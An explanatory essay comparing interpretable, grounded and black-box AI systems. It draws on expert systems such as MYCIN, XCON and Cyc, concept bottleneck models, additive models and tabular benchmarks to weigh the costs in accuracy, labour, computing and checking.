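# Grounded, Explainable AI and Black-Box AI: What Each Costs to Build, Demonstrate and Trust

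## What grounded, explainable and black-box systems are

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data and produces an output, such as a diagnosis, a credit score or a paragraph of text. People can follow every step between the two in some systems, but in many of the most capable ones nobody can, including the engineers who trained them. Some researchers therefore want systems whose workings people can read and whose answers rest on evidence that people can look up. Others would accept an opaque system that has done well in enough tests. The usual complaint about readable, evidence-based systems is that they take longer to build, are less impressive in demonstrations and require more from their engineers.

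Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on what the words mean, and researchers use them loosely. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a long critique of explainable AI research, points out that the field has no agreed definition even of "explainable" or "interpretable".

### The basic terms

A *black box* is a system whose route from input to output people cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says this can happen because the calculation is too complicated for any human to grasp or because its owner keeps it secret. A deep neural network is too complicated, since it may perform millions of multiplications for one prediction, and people could not follow it even if its owner published all its numbers. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret,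 but Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it.

A model is *interpretable by design* when people can read and understand its workings without a separate explanation. Rudin's example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three past offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. A computer found these rules in Florida court data, and a judge could apply them by hand.

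Models vary in how readable they are. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on the subject, calls only the very simplest models "entirely interpretable", such as a decision tree with a few branches. A reader may still understand one part of a larger model, such as a single coefficient among hundreds, or trace how it made one prediction.

A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's output, produced by a separate method after training. For example, when a bank's neural network refuses a loan, a second program might report that the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

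An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what the model computed, and *plausible* if it sounds convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish the two, since an explanation can have either property without the other. They thought that perhaps the worst case is a judge who receives a prediction about a defendant with a persuasive but false explanation. Rudin shows how that could happen. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race, though age and record are both correlated with race in the data. A second program built only to imitate the model's outputs could therefore give the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". That explanation would be false even if the program matched the model's predictions most of the time, because the model did not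 use race.

Nobody can observe a neural network's reasoning directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open problem. The problem also applies to readable models. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other, and they prefer measuring degrees of faithfulness to classifying explanations as faithful or not.

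A system is *grounded* when it ties its answers to evidence outside the model (a document, a measurement, a checked proof) that someone else can inspect. A medical chatbot that links each sentence about a dose to the relevant page of the drug's label is grounded. Engineers usually use the word in this more modest sense. Philosophers also use it when they ask how symbols get their meaning, a dispute that *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025) takes up.

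The meaning of "grounded" varies widely. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes a strict standard in which every factual statement must trace back to a cited passage that supports it. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) sorts systems by how firmly they hold to their evidence. Under best-effort grounding, the model is given documents but may ignore them. Soft grounding uses training or revision to discourage unsupported statements but doesn't rule them out. Hard grounding requires the system to support a claim, revise it or withhold it. A vendor who calls a product "grounded" could mean any of these.

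### Why grounded and explainable are separate properties

An explanation describes how the model works, while grounding concerns the evidence for its answer. A system can do well on one and badly on the other.

A chatbot can be grounded and still be a black box. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The chatbot may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then attached a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The output is identical in both cases. They define a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause the chatbot to produce it. A reader can check the support by opening the document,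 but can't see whether the document influenced the answer.

If the document supports the answer, what caused the answer hardly matters for a simple fact like the capital of Germany. Wallat and colleagues worry more about law and medicine, where the documents are complex enough that a reader may struggle to judge the support and trust the citation instead.

In the reverse case, a system is easy to understand but relies on poor evidence. In 2020, pupils in England received exam grades from a simple algorithm that gave weight to their schools' past results, so each grade was based partly on evidence about other pupils. This favoured rich schools. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* recounts that learning how the algorithm worked did not reassure pupils, and that there were protests in cities around the country.

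| | Answers rest on evidence others can inspect | Answers lack such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **People can follow the workings** | A benefits calculator that applies published rules one at a time and prints the clause number beside each step | A short decision tree fitted to faulty records that nobody can trace |
| **People cannot follow the workings** | A chatbot that cites a document for each claim | A chatbot that answers from memory, with no sources |

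Real systems often don't fit neatly into one of these categories. The English grading algorithm, for example, had evidence that people could inspect, but it wasn't the right evidence for the task.

A grounded answer can still be wrong. As *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, grounding shows agreement with the evidence supplied, which may itself be wrong. A grounding check will also reject a correct answer that the model supplied from memory if the documents don't contain it.

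### Three routes open to an engineer

An engineer who has to justify a system's answers can build a readable model, explain an opaque one afterwards, or rely on testing alone. The engineer can also ground the system in any of these cases by attaching sources to the model.

Rudin argues for readable models wherever the stakes are high. Building one means restricting the model's form, for example by capping the number of rules or forcing the predicted risk to rise with some input. The right restriction depends on the field, so someone who knows the field has to help choose it.

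An engineer who explains an opaque model afterwards can train whatever model performs best. Rudin's main objection is that if the explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, which leaves the engineer with two models to troubleshoot. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) reply in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that this counts mostly against methods that use only inputs and outputs, and that methods that examine a model's internals may do better. They add that a partial explanation can still expose a model that relies on something irrelevant. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, because Rudin's argument shows that these explanations are imperfect, but not how often they mislead or whether the gaps matter.

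Nobody knows how to make large language models, the networks behind modern chatbots, interpretable by design. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-authored, concludes that post hoc methods are often the only tools available for such models.

Relying on testing means checking whether a system's answers are correct without examining how it produces them. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. They distinguish trust, a psychological confidence that may come from understanding or mere familiarity, from reliance, which needs only consistent results that people can verify. They do not propose relying on testing alone, and would keep studying model internals for technical purposes.

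In practice the routes overlap. Boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, are usually considered opaque. *Methods Overview* notes that limiting each tree to a single split produces something close to an additive model, whose score is a sum of separate contributions from each input, and that people can then understand the model.

### Where the debate came from

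Early AI systems were mostly logical and symbolic, and they could show how they reached their conclusions. Expert systems, for example, applied rules taken from human specialists and could display the ones they had used. According to Gunning and Aha in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, these displays did not give users the understanding they needed, and the systems were too brittle for the complexity of the real world. Researchers turned to models that learn from data, which performed much better, but people could see far less of how they worked.

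DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, decided to address this. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), presented at a briefing for prospective contractors, listed questions a user would want to ask such a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" The programme began in May 2017, with 11 teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. Under DARPA's definition, an explainable AI system should give its reasons and convey its strengths, its weaknesses and how it will behave in future.

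The agency funded several strategies: altering deep networks to learn more explainable features, learning models with a readable structure, and inferring an approximate readable model from any black box. But Afroogh and colleagues think the programme pushed post hoc methods into the mainstream and left readable models as something of an afterthought.

It also spread a famous chart from Gunning's briefing, which plotted kinds of model by accuracy and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees at the readable, less accurate end. Gunning labelled the explainability axis "notional". Rudin objects that no data produced the chart and that its axes have no units. The chart is a good record of many engineers' belief that more accurate models are less explainable, but it is not evidence for that belief.

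### Four kinds of cost

The chart shows only one drawback of readability, lost accuracy. There are at least three others, and people who disagree about whether explainability has serious drawbacks are often talking about different ones.

*Computing* is machine time. An engineer may need it to search for a good readable model or to fetch documents every time a user asks a question.

*Specialist labour* is the time of people who know the field or the technique. Someone has to decide which inputs are meaningful to a doctor or a loan officer, and many organisations have no analyst trained to build readable models.

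*Lost accuracy* is the set of cases that the readable or grounded system gets wrong and an opaque rival would have got right. Sometimes the designer sets the price explicitly. One method that Rudin describes looks for the list of rules that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ (lambda) is a number that the designer picks. If λ is 0.01, the method will add a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate on the training data by at least one percentage point. A larger λ gives a shorter list and usually more mistakes.

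*Checking* means finding out whether the answers, sources and explanations are sound. Engineers do some of it before release, and users do the rest, for instance when a lawyer opens each case a chatbot cited.

One of these costs can be traded for another. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay on the extra cost of making AI systems behave as people intend, gives the example of a better-behaved model that scores lower but catches up if the operator runs it twice and keeps the better answer. This replaces the loss of performance with a 100% increase in computing. Similarly, a readable model may avoid losing accuracy because its builders spent an extra year on it, and anyone who compares only the accuracy figures will miss that extra work.

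### The three claims, and what would count as evidence

Testing the claim that such systems are *slower to build* requires a comparison with equal resources. The best evidence would be two teams of similar skill and budget, working on the same task to the same standard, where the team building the readable or grounded system finished later. If both finished together, or if the black-box team spent the time it had saved on debugging, that would be evidence against the claim. Crook and colleagues accuse Rudin of an uneven comparison, because Rudin allows the builders of readable models repeated rounds of refinement but does not ask how well engineers could explain a black box given the same time. They argue that a team with a fixed amount of time must give up some explainability to gain performance, at least on some tasks, while a team with more time may be able to improve both. They also point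 out that an accurate readable model may exist but be impossible to find in a reasonable time. A fair comparison should also consider whether the project is a team's first, since later ones can reuse code and data.

The claim that hard-grounded systems are *less impressive when shown* is about audiences. It would be supported if viewers who saw both systems handle the same questions preferred the opaque one. This could happen because a hard-grounded system withholds an answer when it cannot find support, which looks like failure in a demonstration. The claim would weaken if viewers had no preference, or if they changed their minds once they could check the answers. Even a strong preference would not show which system works better after the sale.

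*More demanding to make trustworthy* is the hardest of the claims to test, because "trustworthy" and "trusted" are easy to confuse. If users like an explanation, or feel surer after reading it, that shows only that the explanation is plausible. Testing the claim means comparing the total work needed to bring each system to the same demonstrated reliability. The claim is true if checking sources and explanations comes on top of all the testing that an opaque system needs. It could easily be false if readable workings let engineers spot in an afternoon a fault that months of testing would have missed. Either way, the readable system still needs tests. Brookings makes that point about the English grades, where understanding the algorithm did not correct it.

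## Writing down the knowledge a system will use

A neural network learns most of its knowledge from examples, and its engineers don't need to know what that knowledge is. The engineers of a readable system often have to get the knowledge from people first and write it down as facts, rules or concepts, which can delay a project before testing starts. Some readable models don't need this step. For example, a computer used court data to find Rudin's rules for predicting arrests. The effort is easiest to see in expert systems, because their builders kept fairly good records of it.

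### How engineers make an expert system

The rules in an expert system have the form "if these conditions hold, then do this", and a separate program applies them. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account of several such projects from an engineer's perspective, lists five steps: recognising the problem, defining the task, designing the system, acquiring the knowledge and maintaining it. The middle three overlap because, as engineers question the experts, they understand the task better and have to change the design.

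Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe, then a medical student, and some colleagues began by going over patient cases with two specialists, repeatedly stopping them to work out how they would choose a treatment. The team turned the answers into rules, ran the program on cases and corrected it.

Writing down the rules made it possible for a program to explain its conclusions. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described how MYCIN explained its recommendations and answered questions about its reasoning. In one consultation about a child, a user could see the three rules that led the program to identify a particular bacterium as a possible cause. Such an explanation is faithful because it shows the rules the program used, but it does not show that those rules are correct or cover enough. In another consultation, Stanford physicians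 started treatment but MYCIN did not recommend it, because it had no rules about infections elsewhere in the body.

### MYCIN against physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer.

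The evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, the best scored 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN and three of the specialists covered every treatable infection. In three cases, MYCIN's prescription did not get majority approval. Each time it had prescribed penicillin alone, and many evaluators wanted two drugs.

Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, and its lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80. But the result is good evidence that hand-written rules could match experts on a narrow task. Yu and colleagues attributed it to the program's detailed knowledge and its systematic checks for rare diseases. They used only ten cases because each evaluator had to study every case and rate 100 prescriptions, so even the test took a lot of expert time.

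MYCIN never went into clinical use, even though its reasoning was readable. Two of its specialists were leaving Stanford just when it needed rules for other infections, and money for extending a program that already worked was hard to find. Its developers had also become more interested in fixing its design in new projects. They could have tried it in a clinic with little extra effort, but they expected doctors to reject it for mundane reasons that had little to do with the quality of its advice.

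### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from hundreds of computer parts. Many orders lacked a necessary part or included incompatible parts, so skilled staff had to check each order and plan its assembly. DEC tried several times to automate the job with ordinary software and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote a rule-based program called R1, which DEC renamed XCON.

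A typical rule applied when the program was placing a certain kind of circuit board and had found enough free slots for it. Following the rule, the program next checked for space on the panel. If two rules applied at once and one covered a more specific situation, the program used that one.

McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years* that the first version took about three person-months and drew on two manuals and conversations with a DEC engineer. It had about 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules and still wasn't finished.

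The extra rules came from showing experts the program's output on harder orders. When an expert spotted a mistake, discussing it usually brought up several related facts that nobody had mentioned before. McDermott concluded that the experts could apparently supply this knowledge only after seeing the program's mistakes. They mistakenly swore that they had told him everything about two parts of the task.

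In late 1979 six experts checked the program on 50 real orders, spending eight hours on the first and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Development up to that point had taken less than one person-year, which suggests that a readable system need not be slow to build. McDermott doubted that conventional programmers could have finished nearly as quickly.

Most of the work came later. From May to December 1980, DEC's factories filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, though people had expected the program to get at least 90% right. The reports divided about evenly among five causes, two of which (bad input data and confusion by the person reporting) were not the program's fault. The other three accounted for faults in roughly a quarter of orders. DEC set up a group of 12 people to look after XCON, and those who maintained the rules needed about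 three months to learn the programming language.

| Date | Rules in XCON | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration |
| September 1979 | 750 | Delivery to DEC |
| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite that removed redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | Use in all DEC's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Use for all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Replacement in development |

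The later counts come from Polit, who thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and from Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987). *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* reported that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year, or some 60 a week. Wright (1993) cites a similar DEC estimate of 40–50% of the product knowledge. XCON still performed well, but it had become so hard to change that DEC designed a new rule language for its successor. People could read any single rule, but they had trouble predicting what would happen when they changed one among thousands.

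Readability accounts for only part of this upkeep, because DEC kept changing its products and a learned system would have needed updating too. A learned system would have had no past orders to learn from for a part that had just gone on sale, while an engineer could write a rule for it the same day.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense, the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how Cyc's staff found and recorded this knowledge. The staff read ordinary texts and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader to fill something in. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the reader knows that "its" means the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would write that fact in a formal logical language,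 generalise it as far as possible while keeping it usually true ("animals have heads") and check it against what Cyc already contained. If two statements clashed, the staff member worked out the context in which each one held, such as a range of years.

Cyc could then answer questions by chaining its rules together. For example, it could infer that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, using rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile". The chain of rules also explains why Cyc reached that answer. The conclusion is likely rather than certain because each rule has exceptions.

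*CYC*, an article from the project's first decade or so, reports that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-made rules and facts. By 2023, 2,000 person-years of work had produced tens of millions. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the total at about 30 million statements for $200 million, or roughly $7 and seven minutes of work per statement, including the cost of the software. More money could not speed this up much, because Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, found that larger teams usually produced less in total as the work became less coherent.

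Reasoning over so much knowledge was also slow. Cyc's general-purpose method for drawing conclusions timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off and relied on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs instead. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided the laborious steps, and often wrote another program based on the answer.

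In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for chains of biological causes that could explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. The chains also led to predictions that researchers could check in patient records, such as that a patient would have slightly raised vitamin D. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many of the predictions were correct. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible case of insider dealing that Cyc flagged because two people had once sat next to each other at work. The company was still interviewing experts for each new customer.

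Liu concludes that Cyc failed. Lenat expected it to start learning on its own, by reading and running experiments, once it knew enough, but it never did. It also never competed on public benchmarks, and its known commercial uses relied on standard techniques that other companies also sold. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Cyc's aims, says that Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, possibly because the system was closed. Given this record, it is hard to call the 2,000 person-years of work on Cyc well spent.

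### Concept bottleneck models

A later approach asks people for much less. They name the concepts that matter, and a neural network learns to recognise them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied networks with two stages:

x → c → y, where c = g(x) and y = f(c).

Here x is the input, such as a knee X-ray; c is a list of scores for human concepts, such as "bone spurs"; and y is the answer, such as the severity of arthritis. The second stage, f, takes only the concept scores as input, not the X-ray.

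Suppose f computes severity as 0.5 + 1.5 × spurs + 1.0 × joint narrowing, with each score between 0 and 1. The first stage gives 0.2 for spurs and 0.9 for narrowing, so the severity is 1.7. A doctor who can see a bone spur on the X-ray can change the 0.2 to 1, which raises the severity to 2.9, whereas an ordinary network has no separate spur score to correct.

In the original method, every training example needs a label for each concept as well as the final answer. For 10,000 X-rays and ten concepts, that means 100,000 extra judgements, many of which only a specialist could make. Koh and colleagues found that their models made about as many errors as ordinary networks on the tasks they tested. But when they also trained an ordinary network to predict the concepts, without requiring it to base its answer only on them, it made fewer errors. An engineer who has the labels can therefore use them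 either to make the model more accurate or to let people correct it.

A bottleneck may also be less readable than it looks. Koh and colleagues favoured training both stages together, to minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts count. This lets the first stage adjust its concept scores in any way that improves the answer. It might learn to score bone spurs at 0.81 in older patients and 0.84 in younger ones, and the second stage could then use the difference as a hidden signal of age. Researchers call this *leakage*. A doctor would read both scores as "probably has bone spurs". If the doctor then correctly changed the score to 1, the hidden signal would disappear and the prediction might get worse.

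Engineers can reduce the problem by training the second stage on the true concept labels, which contain no hidden signals for it to learn. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic doubt in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* They used post hoc explanation methods to examine which parts of the input affected each concept score, and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Those methods have faults of their own, but the result is a good reason not to trust a concept just because it has a familiar name.

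### Two readings of this history

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds researchers back. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it (search and learning) eventually perform far better. In 1997 a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton adds that building in knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle, but usually do in practice because time spent on one is unavailable for the other.

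Lenat and Marcus draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that language models learn to produce plausible text, which can be false. They mention a physician who asked ChatGPT for a source and got a convincing reference to an article that did not exist. Cyc can show every step of an argument and where each fact came from. But they admit that Cyc often has too little knowledge and answers too slowly, and they want to combine the two kinds of system.

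I think Sutton is right about capability. Cyc was the largest attempt to get general intelligence from hand-written knowledge, and learned systems have far surpassed it. Some of the evidence that Lenat and Marcus give against language models is also outdated, such as ChatGPT's failure in 2023 to say whether Romeo dies in *Romeo and Juliet*. But Sutton's examples are mostly tasks like winning a game or recognising a word, where anyone can see whether the system succeeded and nobody needs its reasons. They are weak evidence about decisions that someone has to justify or correct. XCON doesn't fit his pattern very well either, since it did useful work for years on a narrow task that DEC had failed to automate in other ways.

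Writing down rules for a system also takes much less work when somebody has already put them into words. *A Complement to Machine Learning* (Larkin, 2026) describes a product in which a neural network drives a car and a separate set of explicit rules checks its decisions against traffic law. Legislators had already done part of the work that Lenat's staff had to do from scratch. The claims for the product come from the companies that sell it, so they deserve some caution.

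### Language models as drafters

Language models could now do much of the writing. Lenat and Marcus describe an early attempt in which GPT-3 translated an English question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's logical language. The result looked nearly right, but it had the date touching the object, and several terms were wrong. They thought such a draft might still save time, and proposed that Cyc repair each draft and then check whether it could already prove or disprove the statement. GPT-3 is now a very old model, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what current models can do.

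Labelling concepts has changed more. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) notes that early concept models needed people to label every example, and that models trained on captioned pictures have removed that need. Such a model can score how well an image matches the phrase "yellow wing", so nobody has to label thousands of birds. Someone still has to choose the concepts and check on a sample of images that the scores reflect them. An expert is especially important for a concept like "bone spurs", because the model may have seen few good examples. Choosing and checking concepts is a bigger job for Steerling-8B, a language model with a large library of them.

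Checking a draft rule requires judgement as well as proofreading. Cyc's staff checked by hand that each statement was usually true, as general as it could safely be, and in the right context. People who write formal specifications for machine-checked proofs have a similar job, because a computer can't check whether a specification matches what they intended.

XCON's history suggests that a language model would help most with drafting the early rules. McDermott got the first 250 largely from manuals and an engineer's explanations, and a model could probably draft rules like those in an afternoon. Experts supplied the next 500 after seeing the program make mistakes. A current model might catch some of those mistakes itself, but its training data can't include what DEC's staff never wrote down.

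Even the goal was wrong in one respect. DEC had wanted XCON partly because it would add missing parts to incomplete orders, but in July 1980 a factory manager complained that it was doing so. The factories preferred to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest. A language model working from DEC's original request would also have added the missing parts.

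## Readable models for tables of data: accuracy, computing time and labour

Many decisions that people want explained, such as who gets a loan or a hospital bed, start from a table in which each row is a person and each column is a fact about them. A computer can learn a readable model from such a table, so nobody has to write hundreds of rules by hand, as McDermott did for XCON. Researchers have compared readable and opaque models more thoroughly on tables than on other kinds of data, so tables are the best place to check whether readable models predict less accurately.

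### Additive models

Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, gives each column a single weight, so each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. An additive model replaces the weights with curves:

g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ).

Here xⱼ is the value in column j, fⱼ is the curve for that column and b₀ is a baseline. E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability p of "yes". The function g converts p to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

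Suppose a model that predicts whether a patient will die starts from a baseline of −2.0. The patient's age adds 0.8, low blood pressure adds 0.5 and a normal temperature subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.0, which gives a probability of death of 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27%. The baseline alone would have given 12%. A doctor can see how much each fact contributed, and can use the whole curve for age to see how age affects the prediction for other patients.

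Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) considers straight lines too crude for most problems in medicine and criminal justice. For instance, the risk that someone reoffends should fall with age and then level off.

The best-known modern additive model is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which builds its curves from decision trees, as *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) explains. The program cycles through the columns many times, and at each one it fits a small tree that uses only that column to correct some of the remaining error. It then adds up each column's trees to get one curve. Ordinary boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, can mix several columns in one tree, so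 people can't read the result as a set of curves.

The effect of one column sometimes depends on the value in another. An EBM can include such pairs of columns and show each pair as a coloured grid. It has to be limited to a few pairs, because a table with 46 columns has 1,035 possible pairs.

### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree asks a series of questions about a row, and the row ends up at a leaf that holds the prediction. To keep trees short, some programs use the same kind of penalty as Rudin's rule lists and look for the tree that minimises

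error rate + λ × number of leaves.

Finding the best tree is slow because the value of one question depends on the other questions in the tree. Suppose a drug helps women under 50 and men over 50 but nobody else, and the four groups are the same size. Knowing only a patient's sex or only their age doesn't help predict who benefits, but a tree that uses both is always right. CART, the classic tree-building program from 1984, picks the question that helps most on its own, then the next, and never revisits its earlier choices, so it could easily miss this tree.

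A program that guarantees the best tree has to rule out all the others. If a table has 10 yes-or-no columns, there are about 3.3 million ways to build a tree that tests three different columns for each row. With 100 columns, there are about 90 trillion. Modern programs avoid checking most of these trees individually by proving that whole groups of them can't beat the best one found so far. Rudin reports that these programs find accurate, sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets.

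### Does accuracy require complexity?

Leo Breiman, one of CART's inventors, thought that interpretable models are generally less accurate. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) compared single CART trees with random forests, in which 50 or 100 varied trees vote on each answer. The forests made fewer mistakes on all ten datasets. Their error rate was 24.2% on a diabetes dataset, against 25.3% for single trees, and 3.4% at recognising letters, against 12.4%. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

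The same paper described the Rashomon effect, which Breiman named after a film in which witnesses tell different stories about the same events. If a table has 30 columns, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of them for an equation. Many of the resulting equations often have errors within 1% of the lowest, even though they use different columns. Breiman took this as a warning to statisticians who fitted one equation and then announced which factors mattered.

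Researchers now call the collection of good models the *Rashomon set*. If F is a class of models, L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model in the class, then the set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class that is wrong at most 21% of the time.

Rudin, working with Lesia Semenova and others, uses the Rashomon effect to argue against Breiman's view that accuracy requires complexity. The argument has several steps:

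1. In many tables the outcome is noisy, meaning that two people with identical rows can have different outcomes.
2. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new data, because they partly fit accidents in the old data.
3. The analyst therefore has to choose from a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of the models in that class perform about equally well.
4. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones closely. A large set of good models will therefore probably include some simple ones.

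On this account, when the Rashomon set is large, accuracy and simplicity should not seriously conflict. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because the simple models available in 2001 were mostly linear equations and CART trees. An accurate small tree may exist even when CART fails to find one.

Breiman's results partly support the argument. The forest barely helped with diabetes, where the outcome is noisy, and helped enormously with letters, which a person could identify almost perfectly. The pattern has exceptions, though, because the forest also cut errors from 30.4% to 22.0% on a dataset of glass types and halved them on a breast cancer dataset. The argument also implies only that a simple model probably exists when the set is large. It doesn't establish how large the set is for a particular table, or whether a loss of ε is acceptable when errors cause deaths.

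Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, disputed Breiman's view in a comment printed with the paper. Hoadley had fitted an additive scorecard, in which an applicant gains or loses points for each characteristic, and found that versions with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well. The 27-characteristic version slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built from the same data. Hoadley tried adding interactions between characteristics, but none improved the scorecard.

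This result comes from one dataset, supplied by a company that sold scorecards, and a neural network that is now 25 years old. The winning scorecard had 162 weights, only one of which was statistically significant. A lender could use it to see exactly why an applicant scored badly, which helps when the law requires reasons for a refusal, but it was a poor guide to what causes people to miss payments.

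Rudin does not extend the argument to images or language. Whether a picture contains a chair is not a matter of chance, so there is little noise to limit complicated models, and very complicated neural networks dominate. Speech recognition is similar, since a clear recording usually has one correct transcript. A single pixel or sound sample also means little by itself, so a curve for each would explain nothing.

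### Measured accuracy and training time

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of readable models so far. It covers 16 methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for answering yes-or-no questions, tested on 216 real datasets. EBMs were best at predicting numbers, but their lead over symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, was not statistically significant. EBMs also had a slight lead on yes-or-no questions, where most of the other methods were hard to tell apart.

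The benchmark also measured what Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax" on training time. Programs that search for optimal sparse trees took about 100 times as long as ordinary tree builders. Their trees were much smaller but predicted slightly less well, which casts some doubt on Rudin's claim that there is "a world of difference" between CART trees and optimised ones. More flexible readable methods, including EBMs, took 10 to 100 times as long as the simplest ones. These training times were still modest in absolute terms, because the final run had a limit of five minutes on one processor core, although choosing the settings could take up to another 100 minutes.

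Billa and colleagues compared readable methods only with one another. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabArena*, a public benchmark that also includes opaque methods. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51, rejecting the others for faults such as duplicated data or outcomes that nobody really needs to predict. The EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to try, so the model should have had a fair chance.

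TabArena ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess, with an untuned random forest fixed at 1,000. A lead of 400 points means that a method should win ten times for every loss. Elo measures how often a method wins but not by how much, so the benchmark also reports "improvability", which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than this method's, averaged over the datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the ratings as of November 2026:

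| Method | Kind | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque, pretrained | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Opaque, pretrained | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM | Opaque, boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost | Opaque, boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | Readable | 1,254 | 20.6% |

The EBM's rating means LightGBM should beat it on about 71% of datasets. The improvability scores suggest that the margin is usually small, with the EBM's error only around 4% higher than LightGBM's (for example, 10.4% instead of 10%). The EBM entry blends many EBMs with different settings, which makes it harder to read than a single EBM. The best single setting scored 1,220.

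The gap between the EBM and the top-ranked models is much larger. Those models are *tabular foundation models*, neural networks pretrained on a huge number of other tables. TabPFN, an early example, was trained only on artificial tables. Given a new table, such a network uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the remaining outcomes, without further training. TabPFN-3.5 should beat the EBM on about 97% of TabArena's datasets.

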